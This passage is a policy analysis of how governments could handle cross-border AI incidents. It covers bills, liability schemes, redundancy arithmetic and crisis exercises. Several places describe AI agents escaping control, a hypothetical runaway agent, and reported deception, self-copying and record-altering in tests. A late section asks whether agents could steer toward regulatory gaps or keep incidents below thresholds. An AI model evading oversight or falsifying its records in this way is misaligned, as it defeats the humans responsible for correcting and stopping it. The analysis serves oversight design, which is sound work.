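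Only the Commerce Department could try to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

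This is the clearest rule in any of the bills on who acts first, but it applies to very few incidents. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI developers has caused damage on that scale. If Commerce thought a less serious danger justified stopping a model, it could not use the procedure, and no other federal agency could suspend the model instead.

Critics also think the court procedure favours developers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order could cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. He also thinks the bill's limits on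 state legislatures and courts could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

The evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He still called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim is much more critical, but thinks the proposal has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

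Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would have to follow the law, and a court procedure could protect it from another sudden order like the one in June. There is still a good case for involving a judge, because an official who can shut down a company's main product overnight could abuse that power. But a judge could review the government's evidence quickly even if the law set no threshold of 50 casualties. The threshold and the procedure are separate choices, and Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine each.

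*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported within days that the company would change the draft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a tougher proposal. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and evaluators inside the companies would have much the same access as employees. A model's training or use could be blocked if its abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards. States could adopt stricter rules, and a company that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm.

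Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. It has also postponed the initial training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A law that applied to every developer would spare Anthropic from slowing down alone, which gives it a commercial interest in stricter rules.

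### Agreements between governments

Under any of these American bills, Germany and Australia would still depend on what the US government chose to tell them. The Future Society, an AI policy research group, argues that existing ways of sharing information about AI risks and responding to them across borders are inadequate. Its report introduces six pillars for a cross-border incident infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*.

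Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* is more specific about who would act. It starts from the case of xAI's chatbot Grok, which in December 2025 began producing large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities searched the offices of the social network X, and California ordered xAI to stop. But no authority could act for the others, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal.

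The article proposes a rapid response network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese counterpart. Members would have to exchange information within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crossed a border. Separate agreements between governments would oblige each to respond as far as its own laws allowed. Every government would accept a minimum response that even the country with the weakest AI rules could manage.

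The Grok case is a stronger argument for the duty to respond than for the exchange of information. Governments everywhere already knew about the images but lacked a joint response. In the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, public authorities mostly knew nothing. A network of institutes would not have helped them at first, because the institutes have no general right to information from developers. The network would need national reporting laws to be useful.

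An institute that belongs to a ministry cannot bind its whole government, so ministers would have to make the proposed commitments. The US–China incident channel is a step towards such an agreement, but it has no published duty to respond.

Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, expects governments to agree on more once a crisis has frightened them. It therefore wants treaties and response plans drafted beforehand, with the main duties settled and optional parts for different kinds of crisis. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. A draft on phasing down certain refrigerant gases was ready years before governments agreed to it in Kigali in 2016.

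That example shows both the value of preparation and the risk of waiting for political support. A finished draft can save months of negotiation, but even a good one binds nobody until governments adopt it, and several serious AI incidents could happen before they do.

Chatham House also proposes giving national governments emergency powers that take effect automatically when events meet conditions set in advance. Governments could quickly demand data, restrict a system for a limited time and activate international channels. Courts and transparency rules would constrain these powers. AI safety institutes would become official technical authorities and eventually form joint response teams. Allied countries would probably go first because they already share intelligence.

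These emergency powers could help with a runaway agent if the conditions for using them were broad enough. If they applied only to crises that change world politics, such as an AI-designed biological weapon, they would never take effect in the test case. No government appears to have adopted the whole package.

### Paying victims without proving fault

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines ways to compensate people when AI causes harm across borders. One is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it caused even if it was not careless. Others are funds that spread the cost across an industry and rules that direct all claims to one company.

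The main treaties on nuclear liability combine several of these approaches. The operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident even if no one proves it was at fault, and victims do not have to work out whether one of its suppliers was to blame. In return, the treaties generally let countries limit how much the operator has to pay. They also require the operator to have insurance or other financial security.

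A similar rule in the test case would make the developer responsible because it ran the agent. The German supplier and the Australian bank would have to show that the agent caused their losses, but not that anyone had been careless. They would not have to sue either cloud provider. They would still need to know whose agent it was, so they could not begin a claim until the developer identified the agent at hour 48.

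A compensation fund could pay victims sooner and recover the money from the developer later. The American vaccine injury scheme, for example, gets its money from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents. AI companies could pay a similar levy based on their revenue or use of computing power, though careful companies would then help pay for harm caused by careless ones.

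Tran questions whether taxpayers should help. Governments support vaccine schemes partly because vaccination protects everyone, and it's less clear that private AI products benefit the public as much. Losses from an AI catastrophe might also exceed what insurers could pay. Smaller losses with identifiable victims are easier to insure, and some insurers have begun testing policies for financial losses caused by false chatbot answers.

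Claims across borders are also difficult because countries differ in how much they compensate victims, and it may be unclear which country's law applies. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one company, it was hard to say which court should decide the case and under whose law. The paper does not design an institution, because governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one soon.

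No country has a cross-border compensation fund for AI. The EU's revised product liability rules will let people claim for defective software without proving carelessness, but only for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies such as the German supplier cannot use these rules to recover their own losses. Crowell & Moring reports that two US bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

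### What would the proposals change in the test case?

The table shows who would hold each of the four powers. A dash means the proposal does not clearly give the power to anyone.

| Proposal | To be told | To investigate | To order a stop | To coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI emergency preparedness office | The office, through hotlines and interviews | Auditors inside companies | – | The office |
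| CAISSI as lead agency | CAISSI, voluntarily at first | CAISSI, voluntarily at first | – | CAISSI and a White House group |
| Full incident regime | An unnamed agency, within 24 hours | The same agency | – | The same agency |
| FRONTIER Act | CAISSI, in the June draft | Independent auditors | Commerce secretary | CAISSI, in the June draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | – | – | Homeland security secretary | – |
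| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | NSA, before release | Officials can delay release but not stop a running agent | – |
| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce Department | Registered evaluators | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | – |
| Rapid response network | Members tell one another | – | Each country under its own law | The network |
| Ready-made crisis plans | Governments, through emergency channels | National authorities | National authorities, for a limited time | Safety institutes' joint teams |
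| Compensation without fault | – | – | – | – |

At present, nobody has to tell the German and Australian governments about the incident. Some combinations of proposals would change that. If the United States had adopted Ortega's reporting duty, the developer, which recognises its agent at hour 48, would have to tell the US agency by hour 72. If Just Security's network also covered Germany and Australia and took all the time it is allowed, their governments would know by hour 120.

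None of the American bills would clearly allow an order to shut down the agent in the test case, because nobody is hurt and the damage is only in the millions of dollars. Congress could set a lower threshold for briefly suspending one agent than for withdrawing a model from every customer. Officials could then order a developer to suspend the agent for a day while they checked what it was doing, without having to predict 50 casualties.

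| Seam in the test case | Who might close it |
|---|---|
| The US government has no right to hear from the developer | The full incident regime or Cantwell's framework; possibly the FRONTIER Act |
| Several US agencies could claim to coordinate | A preparedness office or a designated lead agency |
| Washington has no duty to tell Germany or Australia | The response network, with both countries covered |
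| The supplier and the bank must prove carelessness | Strict liability |
| US officials cannot clearly order the agent stopped | Nobody, at this level of damage |
| The developer has no duty to tell its victims | Nobody |
| Germany and Australia each have a report but do not compare them | Nobody |
| Servers in two countries need freezing at the same time | Nobody |
| Several countries could claim to lead the investigation | Nobody |

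The lack of comparison between the attacks in Germany and Australia matters most during the first two days, because almost all the proposals depend on the developer discovering its agent's role. Without a new AI regulator, Germany's BSI and the Australian Signals Directorate could agree to compare unexplained attacks on essential services, whether or not they suspected AI.

The proposals also barely cover the cloud providers. The preparedness plans that Wasil and colleagues describe would list a contact at each one, which would help an official who wanted both sets of servers frozen. But the providers would not have to answer at night, preserve the evidence or act at the same time as each other.

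## Would one lead authority work better than several?

Putting one body in charge of AI incidents could mean having a lead authority, which need only coordinate the others, or a single authority, which would receive reports, investigate and issue stop orders on its own. Anthropic's October draft leans toward a single authority, because only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model. The case for a lead authority is much stronger than the case for a single one.

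### What one lead would add

A single lead authority would make the response faster. If several bodies might be in charge, officials have to work out which one is while the agent is still running. With one lead, developers and foreign governments would have a single body to contact. Without one, Germany's BSI in the test case would have to guess whether CISA, the FBI, CAISSI or the Super Intelligence Force could reach the developer's engineers.

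A lead authority is also responsible for looking for steps that nobody has taken. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, warn that dividing a field among agencies can increase risks to the whole system if no agency is responsible for the whole. One of their examples is American finance, which five federal agencies regulate in parts. Critics complained that the agencies duplicated one another's work and that some firms escaped regulation altogether. In 2010 Congress left most of the agencies in place and added a council to watch for risks across the system. In the test case, a lead authority would similarly be responsible for checking whether anyone had contacted Singapore.

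It is also easier to hold one body to account. Freeman and Rossi note that dividing authority can help lawmakers take credit and spread blame, which gives some of them a reason to keep it divided. If Australia had put one official in charge of responding to the Medicare breach from the start, Parliament could have asked that official to explain the delay in telling the Prime Minister's office.

### What several bodies would add

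In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in government against reformers who wanted each task to belong to only one agency. He drew a comparison with an airliner that had landed safely despite a rudder problem because other parts of the aircraft could compensate. *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes his argument that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors.

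OpenAI's staff let their tests continue despite the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. With that kind of check, a second team that had the same logs and no stake in the tests might have decided to stop them.

Separate bodies also bring different knowledge and powers. A bank supervisor knows how long a bank can go without making payments, which an AI specialist probably doesn't. Freeman and Rossi give the example of American competition law, which both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce. The department can bring criminal cases and seek triple damages, while the commission tends to seek orders about future conduct, so it would be misleading to call either redundant.

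Several bodies are also harder for an industry to capture, because a developer that wants lenient treatment has to win over every body that could act against it. Pressure may also come from the government. In RAND's European exercises, described below, officials had to respond to a dangerous AI model from a company that their own government had backed and funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. An agency whose minister had championed the company would be a poor choice as the only body able to stop it.

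### The arithmetic of a second body

Landau's argument drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's summary that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability".

Suppose a body misses 10 per cent of serious AI incidents, or 100 out of 1,000. A second body with the same error rate, working independently, would catch 90 of those 100, so together they would miss 10, or 1 per cent. A third would cut this to 0.1 per cent. In general, if each of *n* independent bodies misses a share *p* of incidents, the share that all of them miss is *pⁿ*.

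The formula holds only if one agency's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Engineers call failures with a shared source common-mode failures, and in nuclear plants and aircraft they come mainly from errors in design and maintenance. In AI incidents, the likely shared source is the developer's failure to disclose what its agent did. If only the developer knows, a second agency will be as uninformed as the first.

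Suppose that half of each body's 100 misses come from that silence. Both bodies then miss the same 50 incidents. Each also misses 50 of the remaining 950 for unrelated reasons, and about three of these overlap by chance. In total, both bodies miss about 53 of the same incidents instead of 10.

| Arrangement | Missed out of 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|
| One body that misses 10% | 100 |
| Two such bodies, failing independently | 10 |
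| Two such bodies, with half of each one's misses shared | About 53 |
| Two such bodies, with every miss shared | 100 |
| Two bodies that rely on each other, each missing 35% | About 123 |

In the last row, each body works less carefully because it expects the other to catch its mistakes. If each misses more than about 32 per cent, the two together miss more than one careful body working alone, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.1, the careful body's error rate.

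The Medicare breach looks like a shared failure, since none of the Australian bodies with an interest in it noticed the agent. Another body would probably have missed it too, unless it had its own way of detecting AI agents, such as routinely searching government server logs for them.

The number of bodies also matters less than how they divide the work. Landau's second body can do the same job as the first, but many of the bodies in an AI incident do different jobs, all of which the response needs. Suppose someone has to notice the incident, report it, trace it, stop the agent and confirm that every copy has stopped. If a different body handles each step and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole response succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With an independent, equally reliable backup at every step, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). Five agencies with one job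 each are therefore far less reliable than five that can cover for one another.

A backup authority can also do harm. If either of two authorities can order a shutdown, and each would independently shut down 5 per cent of harmless agents by mistake, together they would shut down nearly 10 per cent. That error rate may be acceptable for suspending one agent for a few hours, but not for withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

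### When each agency leaves the work to the other

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, examined what happens when agencies can choose how hard to work. Earlier theories had treated agencies' behaviour as fixed. In Ting's mathematical model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences, which may conflict with the leader's.

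In the model, extra agencies can help the leader when the agencies don't share her aims. They help less if even one agency wants roughly what she wants, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would alone. This happens because each agency benefits from the work no matter who does it, and so has a reason to leave it to the others (a collective action problem).

Most bodies in the test case share the goal of stopping the agent, so they are at particular risk of waiting for one another to act, especially if calling the developer means working through the night. A second body is more useful on questions where an agency may have its own agenda, such as whether a developer with large government contracts was careless.

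Ting also found that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from the first. That threat may keep an agency diligent between incidents, but replacing the agency in the middle of one would cause delays. The model defines success as the leader getting what she wants, so it is less useful if the leader is the problem, which is what critics fear about the White House's influence over CAISSI.

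### What simulated crises have tested

Governments and researchers have run many AI crisis exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an invented emergency. CISA's joint programme with industry held two in 2024, hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI. According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and international partners took part. The exercises helped shape a playbook that CISA (2025) released the following January. It explains how companies can volunteer information about AI cybersecurity incidents and what CISA will do with it. The exercises are now mainly of historical interest because they came before the attacks of 2026 and before the US government had defined a control incident.

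RAND's exercises are closer to the test case. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half of each session, the players face a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

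The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted on its own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, but some measures made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

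The players also thought the government had little ability to shut down particular machines and would need help from the companies that made or ran them. They wanted a detailed plan before the crisis but were unsure how the government should coordinate with those companies.

These findings support planning ahead, but they don't show whether one lead works better than several. RAND's players began the game in one committee, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. In a real incident, getting the right people into the same room may be the hardest part.

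*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers, with 15 to 20 players in each session. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a rival model with similar abilities became available for anyone to download.

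The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They relied on the developer's account of its model because they could not check it independently. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. A lead authority could have ended the debate by declaring a crisis, but it would still have depended on the developer for information, as would any second body without its own evidence.

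RAND's *Societal Warfare* games come closest to addressing who should lead. Seven sessions between June 2025 and April 2026 simulated a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' worries about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends naming clear leads for campaigns that cross jurisdictions, because state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. But all the players sat on a simulated White House committee, so the games did not compare responses with and without a lead.

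Other exercises had different aims. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon in April, with participants from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The event included some of the companies needed to test who would call whom, but its purpose was to develop AI tools for defending the Army's networks.

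*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise that gave players separate roles, including the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They had to deal with conflicting priorities and with what each institution missed. This design is better suited to finding gaps between institutions than one in which everyone sits together and hears the same briefing.

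These exercises can't show how often a real response would fail. The organisers choose the facts, the players are few and mostly already interested in AI, and nobody loses a job over a bad decision. A person may also have to guess what the AI would do. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people in which its writer played the rogue AI. Role-playing the AI is useful for provoking discussion, but a person's guess is weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave.

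A better test would run the same incident many times, with a named lead in half the sessions. The BSI, the Australian Signals Directorate, the developer and both cloud providers would sit in separate rooms, and each would know only what it would know in reality. The organisers could measure how long the groups took to connect the two attacks and freeze both sets of servers. Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed exercises on AI agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov, so officials may be interested in such a test.

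### Could an AI agent steer towards the gaps?

So far, this section has covered harm that falls by accident into gaps no authority is responsible for. Most of the 2026 incidents fit that description. Claude came upon the Philadelphia police form by chance, and OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while looking for statistics. Nothing public suggests that either agent took into account which agency would respond.

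But AI agents do look for technical weaknesses. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review. Somani and colleagues report that researchers have found warning signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models, and that such abilities could help future models evade human oversight. In the British institute's 2026 test, an agent altered its records after its actions were challenged.

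An agent that hides from its operator is very different from one that chooses a target because two regulators have not agreed who is responsible for that target. An agent that moves from a server in Ireland to one in Singapore may just be looking for a computer that works.

Researchers could test in a closed environment whether an agent chooses its route to avoid supervision or for technical convenience. They could give it two equally easy routes to its goal, tell it that an authority was watching one of them, and then switch which route the authority watched. If the agent kept switching to the unwatched route, it would be responding to supervision. Investigators could also search the logs of real incidents for references to agencies or borders, although an agent's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced it.

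How much a government should publish depends partly on whether harm falls into gaps between authorities only by accident or whether someone can exploit those gaps. If it happens only by accident, publishing who leads is almost entirely beneficial, because developers and victims learn whom to call. If AI agents can exploit the gaps, or criminals can direct agents to do so, a published plan also shows where one body's responsibility ends and how much damage would trigger a response. An attacker could then keep each incident just below that level.

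Steering would also undermine Landau's arithmetic. Two independent bodies miss only 10 incidents in 1,000 if incidents arrive at random, but an agent that could work out which kinds of incident both bodies would miss could cause only those kinds.

Keeping the whole plan secret would be a poor defence, because an attacker might still find a gap by trial and error, and an honest developer wouldn't know whom to tell about a problem. A government could publish the names and contact details of the lead authority and its deputy, but keep its monitoring methods and some of its thresholds private. If AI agents turned out to steer around authorities, overlapping powers would also become more valuable, because an agent that avoided one authority might still be caught by another.

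### Several bodies and a rule on who goes first

A government can have several authorities and still coordinate them. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) treat overlap and coordination as separate choices in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*. Two agencies can have the same power, for example, and agree in advance on which will use it first. The best arrangement probably differs among the four powers.

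| Power | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | One address that copies every report to several bodies | The reporter makes one call, and no single official can lose the report |
| To investigate | At least two bodies with separate sources of evidence | One can catch the other's mistakes |
| To order a stop | The lead acts first; a second body may act if the lead has not decided within a set time | The agent does not keep running because one office is slow |
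| To coordinate | One lead with a named deputy | Two coordinators could give conflicting instructions |

The lead authority could still make the wrong decision about whether to order a shutdown. If it has considered a case and refused, the second body should need new evidence or a judge's approval to override it. Otherwise, any one nervous official could force a developer to shut down.

Requiring every body to agree before anyone can stop an agent would be much worse. Freeman and Rossi describe how a power line across federal land may need approval from many agencies, any of which can block it. That may be tolerable for a power line, but a runaway agent would keep running while the agencies decided.

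Merging all the agencies would be hard and would not solve the problem, according to Freeman and Rossi. Divided authority often builds up one law at a time into an arrangement nobody would vote for as a whole, but agencies, congressional committees and the groups that benefit then defend it. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and that most joint policymaking between agencies is voluntary. Agencies can therefore agree, without waiting for Congress, on the order in which they will act, as long as none claims a power it doesn't have.

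An agreement between agencies is not enough by itself. By 2010, American food safety involved at least 15 federal agencies and 71 agreements between them. Government auditors had found "ineffective coordination" two years earlier. A rule on AI incidents would have to be short enough to use during an emergency in the middle of the night, and the agencies would need to practise using it with the developers and cloud providers.

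Suppose the United States had named CISA as lead and CAISSI as its deputy in the test case. At hour 48 the developer would call one number, and CISA, CAISSI, the FBI and the FTC would all receive the report. CISA would ask the developer to cancel the agent's credentials and would call the BSI and the Australian Signals Directorate. CAISSI would use records from the two cloud providers, if they agreed to share them, to check the developer's claim that every copy had stopped. If the developer refused to act, the FTC could seek a court order, provided it had legal grounds.

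Such a plan would not put CISA in charge of the BSI or the Australian Signals Directorate. The three countries would need a separate agreement, which could, for instance, have the country able to reach the developer lead on stopping the agent and each victim's country lead on recovery. Germany and Australia would have good reason to insist on seeing the cloud records themselves, because if both relied on Washington's summary of the developer's account, all three governments would be relying on one source of evidence.
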